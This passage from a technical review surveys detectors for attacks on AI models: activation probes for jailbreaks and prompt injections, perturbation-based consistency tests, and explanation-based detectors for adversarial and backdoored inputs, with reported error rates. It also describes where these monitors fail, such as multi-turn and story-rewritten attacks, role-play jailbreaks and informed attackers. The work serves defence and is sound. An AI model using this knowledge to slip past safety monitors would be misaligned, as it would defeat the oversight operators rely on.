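where v is the head's own list of weights. With a single head, the harmful passage scores 5 in both the short and the long prompt. If a second head peaks at 2, the total is 7, however much code surrounds the passage.

When a classifier uses the maximum score across tokens, a single harmless token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless 20-token prompt would almost never cause a false alarm, but a harmless million-token prompt would cause one about 63% of the time. One version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts in the test.

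The team's preferred design is a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then the maximum over all windows. If the weights are equal, a stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.4, which is too low to raise an alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5 still give an average of 5.

The table shows error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge each input. None of these probes was trained on long prompts.

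| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| MultiMax | 8% | 0.4% | 31% | 5% | 45% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

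The new designs largely solved the problem of long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved it, but was 22 times as expensive. Conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns remained hard to detect, as did attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

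These rates depend on how the team set the thresholds. They treated a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. With the resulting thresholds, the windowed probe flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts and 7% of short security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, though larger, did worse on the security questions, flagging 14% of them.

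The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the best version helped a little, but choosing a better design helped over 13 times as much. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It found solutions similar to MultiMax without starting from one.

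Probes and language models can also be combined in a cascade. The probe clears prompts that score below a low threshold, flags those that score above a high one, and passes the rest to the language model. One such cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

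### What a probe learns from its examples

A probe uses whatever separates the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones in its training data, which may have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activations in models from three families, with 4 billion to 72 billion weights. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

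Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as falling by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other collections, but their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on unfamiliar harmless prompts and 56 to 99 points on unfamiliar harmful ones. One probe on a 27-billion-weight model detected none of the harmful prompts in one collection and about 1% in another.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first compared them with naive Bayes, an old method that counts words and short phrases and has no access to the model. Naive Bayes was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data, so testing probes on such data can't show that the activations contribute anything beyond the vocabulary.

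In the next experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased them to remove the typical phrasing of the original collection. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases correctly across the six combinations of model and dataset that Wang and colleagues report. The form of a request had evidently affected the probes' classifications more than its subject had.

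Individual words also affected the classifiers, which had false-positive rates between 40% and 80% on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The training data is partly to blame. If nearly all the harmful examples are short commands and the ordinary ones are more varied, a probe can separate them by form alone. Better examples might therefore produce a better probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested this idea on prompt injections.

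AgentDojo is a simulation in which AI agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. Researchers usually train an injection probe on conversations that contain an attack, labeling the moment just after the agent reads the injected text as positive and the other moments as negative. But the injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. On AgentDojo, a simple classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

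Kale and Vishwanath therefore paired each attack with two kinds of harmless counterpart. One was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and the other kept the attack's formatting but replaced its content with a harmless notice. They trained new probes with both kinds and added attacks without the special formatting, so that the probes could not identify attacks by formatting alone. For each kind of text, the table shows the share that the probes flagged, as a median over six models.

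| Text | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

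In familiar applications, the matched examples removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss in detection. In new applications, the probe gave both attacks and harmless inputs lower scores, so it also missed many more attacks at the same threshold. Neither version had trained on harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting. A third of these still caused false alarms in familiar applications, which could be a nuisance for an agent that reads office email.

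Operators most need a probe to catch the attacks that would actually have fooled the agent. Kale and Vishwanath set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal material in the training applications. It then caught a median of 95% of these attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones. Some of this success may come from AgentDojo's reuse of the same attacker's account details within each familiar application. The study did not test informed attackers. Its findings are directly relevant to current practice, because Anthropic and others run injection probes on the material their agents read.

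### Asking the model to classify the input

Another way to improve a probe is to change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to label the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction and lets the model answer the original message as usual. Because the model keeps its intermediate results for the message, it only has to process about 29 extra tokens.

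David and Fomin tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B with 13 collections of prompts. They left one collection out of training each time. This is a stricter test than mixing all the collections, which exaggerated performance by 8 to 16 points in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). The table shows the average change in AUC, in hundredths, on the nine collections that contain attacks.

| Text added after the message | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
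|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Instructing the model to classify inputs as malicious or benign raised the AUC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and collection. Surprisingly, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well. Being asked to classify seems to help even without a description of the classes.

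On Gemma, the instruction may help partly because it makes different attacks look more alike. Each collection has a direction in feature space that runs from the average harmless prompt to the average attack. Without an added instruction, these directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. An instruction to classify raised the average to 0.90. A probe that learns one direction can then work for many kinds of attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama, which gained the most, a direction learned from some collections already worked well on the others.

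The wording matters more when few false alarms are acceptable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, asking about malicious and benign inputs raised the average share of attacks caught from 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma. Using the labels A and B instead lowered the share on Llama to about 22%. David and Fomin treat the size of these changes as uncertain because results vary a lot at such a strict threshold. However, the meaningful labels beat A and B on all nine collections for both models.

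These results look far better than those of Wang and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured success differently. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed. If every unfamiliar attack scores just below the threshold and every ordinary prompt scores lower still, the probe catches nothing, yet its AUC is 1. David and Fomin report AUCs of 0.80 or more on unseen collections, even without the added instruction. They also trained on many collections at once, which makes the probe less likely to rely on patterns specific to any one of them. But a probe that misses about half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate is still a weak defense on its own, and David and Fomin do not claim that it detects harmfulness as such.

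### Neighbours and tensors

Two further detectors from 2026 use more elaborate classifiers. SALLIE, which Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, designed for models that accept text and images, compares the last token's activations with a stored library of labelled examples. At each layer it finds the k most similar examples and calculates the share that are attacks. It then averages over a range of layers:

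score = average over layers of (attacks among the k nearest examples / k)

Suppose k is 5, the detector uses three layers, and four, five and three of the nearest examples in those layers are attacks. The shares are 0.8, 1 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8. Unlike the nearest-neighbour outlier tests, SALLIE needs examples of attacks. Its library contained about 20,000 attacks and 45,000 harmless inputs.

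The tensor method of Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, starts from a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with one entry for each combination of prompt i, token position j and activation k. It approximates this table with 20 patterns:

X[i, j, k] ≈ a₁[i] × b₁[j] × c₁[k] + … + a₂₀[i] × b₂₀[j] × c₂₀[k]

The value a₁[i] measures how strongly the first pattern appears in prompt i. Twenty such numbers summarise each prompt, and a small classifier uses them to recognise jailbreaks. Each layer has its own set of these numbers and its own classifier. When a new prompt arrives, the system skips every layer whose classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7, which is meant to disrupt the attack while leaving the rest of the model working.

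Azov and colleagues tested their detector on about 1,550 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. The attacks included jailbreaks and prompt injections, in both text and images. The image injections came from two collections that were not in the training data, but the text injections came from a source that had also supplied training examples. Kadali and Papalexakis tested their detector on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. The jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, and none had been optimised by a program.

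SALLIE had some serious failures in the broader test. With Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, it caught all 646 attacks in images but missed 39% of text jailbreaks and 32% of text injections. With Gemma 3 4B, it caught 99% of the image injections from one collection and none of the 140 from another. An overall score would have hidden these differences between attack types and collections. Azov and colleagues had chosen thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, but in the test SALLIE flagged 11% of harmless images with Phi-3.5 and 6% of harmless texts with Gemma 3.

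Resetting the threshold sometimes fixed much of the problem. The researchers tested SALLIE on Gemma 4 E2B, keeping the other settings they had chosen using different models. Adjusting only the threshold raised the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, from 0.68 to 0.98 on images and from 0.62 to 0.79 on text. An operator who changes models should therefore expect to recalibrate the detector and may also need to choose new layers.

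The tensor method blocked 78 of the 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of the 100 harmless prompts intact. With so few prompts, the true blocking rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 85%, even for jailbreaks from the same source. These figures also measure something different from SALLIE's, because Kadali and Papalexakis judged the model's answers instead of counting alarms. They counted a garbled reply to a jailbreak as a successful block, and they tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed, so that its own refusals would not inflate the result. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through asked the model to play a character and repeated the demand throughout the prompt.

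## Detectors that disturb the input and watch the answer

Unlike probes, most consistency tests need only the model's answers, not its activations. They change an input in ways that should not matter, run the model again and measure how much the answer changes. Slightly blurring a photo of a dog should not change the answer from "dog" to "truck", and rewording a request for a bread recipe should not make the model refuse.

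The model's answer to an adversarial example or a machine-made jailbreak tends to change too easily when a detector disturbs the input. With a backdoor trigger, the answer tends to change too little, because the trigger can still determine the answer however much the rest of the image changes.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to work. Their detector removes some of the detail and checks whether the answer stays the same:

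1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of each class.
2. Make simplified copies, for example one with fewer shades of colour and one with smoother pixels.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones.
5. Flag the image if the largest of these sums exceeds a threshold.

The sum ranges from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when they put all their probability on different classes. Suppose an altered photo of a dog gets 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "dog", and a smoothed copy gets 0.2 and 0.8. The sum is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag this photo.

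Different simplifications undo different attacks. On handwritten digits, the researchers rounded every pixel to black (0) or white (1). If an attacker darkens a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, rounding restores it. Rounding cannot undo an attack that turns a few pixels from black to white, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, can remove such isolated specks.

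The simplification also has to leave ordinary images recognisable to the classifier. Reducing CIFAR-10 photos to one bit per colour channel changed the classifier's answers on ordinary photos so much that the threshold had to be 1.9997 to keep false alarms near 5%. At that threshold, the test caught about 1% of attacks.

With the best combinations of simplifications, the detector caught an average of 98% of successful attacks on the digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Its false-positive rates were 4%, 5% and 8%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of examples from a simple one-step attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes than their simplifications can undo.

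They also found that an informed attacker succeeded on the digits at most 1% of the time when the changes stayed within a commonly used limit. But *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger attacks could evade the combined detector with little visible distortion.

### Dropout uncertainty

The uncertainty score that Feinman and colleagues combined with kernel density disturbs the network instead of the image, by switching off random units in each of its 50 runs. Developers normally use this technique, called dropout, only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. For each class, the detector computes the variance of the probability p over the runs:

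variance = (average of p²) − (average of p)²

It then averages the variances over all classes. If "truck" gets 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half, its variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. If "truck" gets 0.9 in every run, its variance is zero.

Many adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, where dropping a few units can change the answer. On CIFAR-10, an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed made the network more uncertain about 83% of the images. When the same attack continued well past that point, the share was only 4%. A detector that flags only unstable answers would tend to miss the images from the longer attack, even though the attacker did nothing to evade the detector.

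The method also requires a network with dropout. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) considered this a drastic limitation because newer training techniques were working better. *APRICOT* (2019) tried the score on printed patches that fool object detectors. The score seemed useful because many of the resulting errors lay near a class boundary, but ordinary mistakes and unusual-looking objects made the results harder to interpret. A later re-test showed that attackers who know about the defense can evade dropout uncertainty.

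### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) disturbs the image much more heavily, by blending it with other images like a double exposure. A parrot blended with a truck looks like neither, so a classifier usually spreads its probability over several classes. If a photo of a cat contains the white-square trigger, the square usually remains visible after blending, and the tampered model still classifies the image as a parrot with high confidence.

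STRIP measures how spread out each prediction is by its entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose there are four classes and the model gives a blended copy of the cat photo the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The first class contributes about 0.03 to the entropy and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of 0.17 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If a blended copy of an ordinary photo gets (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the contributions are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 1.28 nats.

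STRIP averages the entropy over all the blended copies and flags the image if the average is below a threshold, which the defender can set using only clean images. In one test on CIFAR-10, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was 0.28 bits, or about 0.19 nats. STRIP would therefore flag an image whose copies averaged 0.17 nats and pass one whose copies averaged 1.28 nats.

This score does not depend on whether the copies get the same label. If one copy gets 0.97 for "dog" and the next gets 0.97 for "truck", the average entropy is still 0.17. An ordinary image can therefore cause a false alarm if the classifier stays confident about the blends. This may be why STRIP did worst on handwritten digits, where the average entropy of ordinary images was about a fifth of that on CIFAR-10. At a 1% false-positive rate, it missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger, but none of the triggered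 images from CIFAR-10 or a road-sign dataset.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against triggers that affect only certain classes, such as a square that makes the model label cats as parrots but does not change its labels for trucks. An informed attacker who had tampered with the model could also remove the difference in entropy between ordinary images and images with the trigger. But doing so raised the entropy of ordinary images above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes, so a defender could still have noticed a problem with the model.

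### SCALE-UP

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image instead of blending it. It makes five copies, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 with a cap at the maximum brightness. The image's score is the share of copies that keep the original label. An ordinary photo soon becomes so washed out that its label changes, so a photo that keeps its label in all five copies, for a score of 1, is suspicious. Unlike STRIP, this test needs only the model's labels, not its probabilities.

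The table compares AUCs on CIFAR-10. The SCALE-UP figures are for a version that uses 100 clean images per class.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| The same small patch on every image | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A faint pattern over the whole image | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| A slight warping of the whole image | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| A different hidden pattern for each image | 0.50 | 0.95 |

STRIP did no better than guessing on the last two triggers, probably because blending spoils a warp or a pattern made for one particular image. Brightening evidently leaves enough of these triggers intact for detection.

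Ordinary images from some classes also keep their labels when brightened, which causes false alarms. With a set of clean images, SCALE-UP can compare each score with what is normal for the predicted class, but this raised the average AUC only from 0.928 to 0.933. An attacker who knew about the defense and controlled the model's training reduced SCALE-UP's AUC to 0.47, but this made the backdoor much more fragile, and a little random noise often stopped it from working.

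### One measurement that points both ways

The invented figures below show what happens when a defender uses the same measurement, the share of disturbed copies that keep their label, for both kinds of attack.

| Input | Label kept after a light blur | Label kept after heavy blending |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 95% | 30% |
| Adversarial example | 20% | 25% |
| Photo with a trigger | 99% | 98% |

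A detector that flags any photo keeping its label in fewer than half of the blurred copies catches the adversarial example but misses the photo with the trigger. One that flags any photo keeping its label in over 90% of the blended copies catches the trigger but misses the adversarial example. Detection also depends on the strength of the disturbance. A light blur barely separates the photo with the trigger from an ordinary photo, and heavy blending barely separates the adversarial example from an ordinary photo.

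A defender can run both tests, but their false alarms add up: if each flags a different 1% of ordinary photos, together they flag 2%. The type of attack also doesn't always determine whether the model's answer will be fragile or stable when the input is disturbed. A median filter would erase a one-pixel trigger, so that backdoor is fragile. The adversarial examples that went well past the class boundary were unusually stable under dropout.

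### Random changes to a prompt

The suffixes that programs attach to harmful requests are even more fragile than adversarial images. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and about 50% on Llama 2.

A defender doesn't know whether a prompt has an adversarial suffix, so SmoothLLM makes N copies and changes random characters throughout each one. The model answers every copy, and a judge program decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request. If more than half comply, SmoothLLM returns one of those answers; otherwise it returns one that doesn't comply. SmoothLLM is a defence more than a detector, but the operator could also use the judge's decisions to raise an alarm.

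Let α be the chance that the attack fails on any one copy. If the copies are independent, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

P(stopped) = Σ (N choose t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With α = 0.8, ten copies stop the attack 99% of the time. With α = 0.4, ten copies stop it only 37% of the time, and twenty copies only 24%. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so adding copies weakens the defense if the attack usually survives the changes.

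Using just two copies, which takes one extra model call, reduced the success rate of the suffixes from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. An attack that the researchers designed against SmoothLLM did no better than the original attack.

Changing characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77% to 70%. One remedy is to use the copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt if it passes, which takes another model call. Heavier changes can also cause judging errors. When a model replied that a garbled prompt made no sense, some judges counted the reply as compliance because it wasn't a refusal.

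### Comparing the answers

SmoothLLM's vote is poorly suited to prompt injections, because the answers may contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. For example, an injected instruction might make a spam filter answer "not spam". *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead makes eight variants of a prompt and compares the model's answers with one another. It makes the variants by inserting punctuation or other characters, or by translating the prompt into another language and back. It inserts more characters into sentences full of repeated words, since role-play jailbreaks often repeat their instructions.

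JailGuard turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar every pair of answers is. Suppose there are three answers. The first two are identical, and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The first answer's similarities to all three are (1, 1, 0.5), and the third's are (0.5, 0.5, 1). Dividing each list by its sum gives Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and R = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

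D = Q₁ ln(Q₁/R₁) + Q₂ ln(Q₂/R₂) + Q₃ ln(Q₃/R₃)

Here D is about 0.19, above the 0.02 threshold the researchers used for text on GPT-3.5, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If the third answer's similarity to the others were 0.9, D would be about 0.005 and the prompt would pass.

JailGuard's divergence test can miss an attack when the model refuses all eight variants, because the answers are nearly identical. It therefore needs a separate rule that flags the prompt when every answer is a refusal. A language model with a backdoor could also produce low divergence by giving the same malicious answer to every variant. Gao and colleagues suggested adapting STRIP to text by replacing random words and treating a constant answer as the warning sign, the opposite of JailGuard's main test.

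In the version of the study published in 2025, JailGuard was 86% accurate on text prompts and 83% accurate on prompts with images. Attacks made up 40% of the text dataset, far more than in ordinary use. Accuracy on harmless prompts was above 80%, so the false-positive rate could be almost 20%.

### The cost in extra runs

| Detector | Extra runs per input |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 2 or 3 |
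| Dropout uncertainty | 50, but only through the last layers |
| STRIP | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | 5 |
| SmoothLLM | 1 to 19 |
| JailGuard | 8, or 4 with little loss of accuracy |

Extra runs add fairly little time for an image classifier, which can process the copies together. With ten copies, STRIP took 6.1 milliseconds per road sign, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. A language model has to write a whole answer for each variant, so JailGuard's eight variants could multiply the computation for a request by about nine. A linear probe adds almost no computation by comparison. If the model is an agent, the operator also has to stop it from acting on the variants, or it might send the same email eight times.

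### Attacks that survive rewording

A jailbreak written in ordinary language doesn't depend on exact characters, because a capable language model can usually understand text with a few misspelled words. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, a program that refines jailbreaks in plain language, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, instead of changing random characters, and trains a network to choose among the rewrites. In tests with three models and three attacks, this balanced safety and usefulness better than other defences. But a faithful rewrite may also preserve a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as an invented scenario that makes a harmful request seem reasonable.

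The best way to change the input also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms was the best way to detect plainly worded injections, but worked poorly against role-play templates. Plain injections can presumably escape detection too. If a web page contains the line "now translate this into French" and the model obeys every reworded version, all the answers will be in French and agree with one another.

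Harmless prompts can be fragile in the same way as attacks. Changing one digit in a sum changes the correct answer, and a request for a poem can produce a different poem each time. A consistency test is therefore better suited to tasks with stable answers, such as sorting emails, than to a general chatbot.

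## Explanations as evidence of attack

A consistency test shows whether a model's answer stays the same when the input is disturbed, but not which part of the input produced it. An attribution is meant to show this by scoring each part's contribution. For instance, it could show that the white square made a tampered model label a photo of a cat "parrot".

An automatic detector can search attribution scores for patterns that are more common in attacks than in ordinary inputs. This works even if the scores are incorrect, as long as attacks reliably change them. But a person who reviews an alarm needs the scores to be correct, because a misleading explanation can make them dismiss a real attack or turn away a harmless customer.

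### Calculating an attribution

The best-known method uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings that comes from game theory. Each player's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. For a classifier, the players are parts of the input, and a program replaces any part that hasn't joined yet with something neutral, such as grey pixels.

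Suppose the photo has just two parts, the cat and the white square.

| Visible parts | Probability of "parrot" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Cat only | 0.05 |
| Square only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

If the square joins first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60. If it joins second, it raises it from 0.05 to 0.95. Averaging over the two orders gives

Shapley(square) = ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.70

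Shapley(cat) = ½ × (0.05 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.15

The values add up to 0.85, the difference between the model's output when shown both parts and when shown neither. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or over a million for 20 parts, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

Leave-one-out is a simpler method that removes each part once and records how far the probability falls, which gives the square 0.90 and the cat 0.35. A gradient attribution instead measures how fast the output changes when each pixel changes very slightly.

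These methods measure different things, so they can disagree even when each calculation is correct. Suppose an attacker adds two white squares, and either one alone raises the model's score for "parrot" from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing one square changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both squares 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.4. Gradients have a similar weakness, because a network can rely heavily on a feature whose gradient is small, as Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK*, a review of explanations in computer security.

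### Early detectors for images

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector that uses SHAP values. They started from the theory that classifiers use both features that survive small changes to the image, like the wheels of a car, and faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. A small adversarial change mostly affects the faint patterns, so the model's wrong answer should depend on an unusual mix of features.

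For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the detector calculates a SHAP value for every possible class. Fidel and colleagues call the resulting table a signature. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a photo of a car "cat". The signatures of ordinary car photos had five distinctive rows. The altered photo's signature kept two of them and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. The researchers admit that their reading of this example is speculative, but it fits the theory.

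Fidel and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell the signatures of ordinary images from those of adversarial ones, using many attacks with varied settings. The detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They also report high scores on attacks that were not in the training data.

Two years later, Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, managed without any examples of attacks. Their method is an outlier test on explanations:

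1. Calculate a gradient attribution for every training image, which gives one score per pixel.
2. For each class, train a small network to compress the 784 scores to 64 numbers and then rebuild the original scores.
3. When a new image arrives, explain the model's answer and pass the explanation through the network for the predicted class.
4. Flag the image if the rebuilt explanation differs too much from the original one.

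The networks have learned to rebuild only the explanations of ordinary images, so they make larger errors on unusual ones. At a standard attack strength, the average AUC was 0.958 against a single-step attack and 0.994 against two multi-step attacks. But Ko and Lim tested only on handwritten digits, which are centred on a blank background. Explanations of photographs vary more, so an unusual one would probably be harder to spot.

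### The spread of the scores

A third early detector, *ML-LOO* (2020), uses only the spread of an explanation's scores. Yang, Chen and colleagues noticed that leave-one-out scores vary more across an adversarial image than across an ordinary one. They suggest this is because an attack pushes the image into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects on the model's answer.

They measured the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

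spread(x) = Q₇₅(scores of x) − Q₂₅(scores of x)

If the middle half of an ordinary photo's scores runs from −0.001 to 0.002, the spread is 0.003. If an attack widens that range to between −0.02 and 0.03, the spread rises to 0.05.

This works badly when the attacker makes the model very confident in the wrong answer, because removing one pixel then hardly changes the output. Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality also work badly against such attacks. But neurons in the middle layers may respond erratically even if the final answer is stable, so Yang and colleagues also calculated how much each pixel contributes to those neurons. A small classifier combines the spreads.

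The table shows one of their harder tests, against an attack that searches for a very small effective change.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with an uncertainty score | 0.637 | 7% | 16% | 29% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.717 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.945 | 0% | 52% | 80% |
| ML-LOO | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |

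ML-LOO did best at every threshold, but at a 1% false positive rate it still missed two-thirds of the attacks. In another test, where its AUC was 0.995, it caught 86% of attacks at the same rate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since removing each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photo separately requires 3,072 extra runs of the model.

Yang and colleagues report that ML-LOO remained competitive against an attacker with full access to the detector. They designed that test themselves, and independent attacks later overturned similar claims about local intrinsic dimensionality.

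Bhusal and colleagues tried the same idea with two measures of spread. A measure based on the interquartile range did better on digits, catching 94% of attacks, while the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle score) caught 82%. On CIFAR-10, the median absolute deviation did better, catching 94% compared with 83%.

The choice of explanation mattered even more. The spread of gradients differed clearly between ordinary and adversarial images. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, showed no statistically significant difference in spread. Whether an explanation reveals an attack can therefore depend on how the defender calculates it, even for the same model and attack.

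### SentiNet and small regions that control the answer

An adversarial sticker or backdoor trigger often occupies one small area of an image, so a detector can test directly whether that area determines the model's answer. SentiNet, a detector from 2018, uses attribution only to find a suspect region. It then pastes that region onto clean images and counts how often the model gives them the same label as the suspect image.

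Suppose the suspect region is the white square. Pasting it onto 100 photos of dogs, trucks and boats might change the model's label to "parrot" for 95 of them. Pasting on a patch of grass from an ordinary photo would change very few labels.

A large patch can also change the answer just by covering up the dog. SentiNet therefore pastes a second patch of the same shape, filled with a meaningless pattern, and records how confident the model is. If the model stays confident about the dog with the meaningless patch but answers "parrot" with the square, the contents of the square must have caused the wrong answer. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images and flags anything outside it.

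This is stronger evidence than an attribution alone. If the attribution picks out the wrong region, pasting that region elsewhere will usually have little effect, so the mistake is unlikely to cause a false alarm, though it can still cause a missed attack.

SentiNet was designed for attacks that are confined to one region of an image and work on many images. It has no region to cut out when an attacker changes every pixel slightly or warps the whole picture. Some ordinary objects also behave like triggers, as the tennis ball did for Khaddaj and colleagues. A SentiNet user would have to decide whether to treat these objects as attacks.

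### A face detector that needed retuning

AmI, a detector also from 2018, checked whether a face recognition model was relying on something other than the face. It first found the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses. Then it made a copy of the model with those neurons strengthened and the others weakened. If the copy and the original identified different people, AmI flagged the photo.

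Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tested AmI again and found that its results depended heavily on a setting called β, which controls the strengthening. AmI multiplies each chosen activation by

2.15 − e^(−x/β)

where x is the activation's height above the minimum, in standard deviations. For x = 2, the multiplier is 1.18 with the default β of 60 and 1.37 with a β of 8.

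At the default setting, AmI caught 19% and 40% of attacks in two tests with adversarial patches, compared with published figures of 97% and 98%. Ma and Ye reproduced the published figures exactly by lowering β to 8, but matching the published results for other attacks required values of 12, 14, 16.5 and 19. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the right value.

The original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI with β set to 5 on 6,705 images from a strong attack. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the face recognition model, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that had not. At the default setting, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 such images and missed 3 of the 13 that had fooled the model. The attack had also altered the images that did not fool the model, so 92% is not a false-positive rate for everyday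 photos, but it does suggest that AmI achieved its perfect detection rate by flagging nearly everything.

Ma and Ye also got different results with different operating systems and different software for running the network, although they tested this on only a few images.

### Unstable and unfaithful explanations

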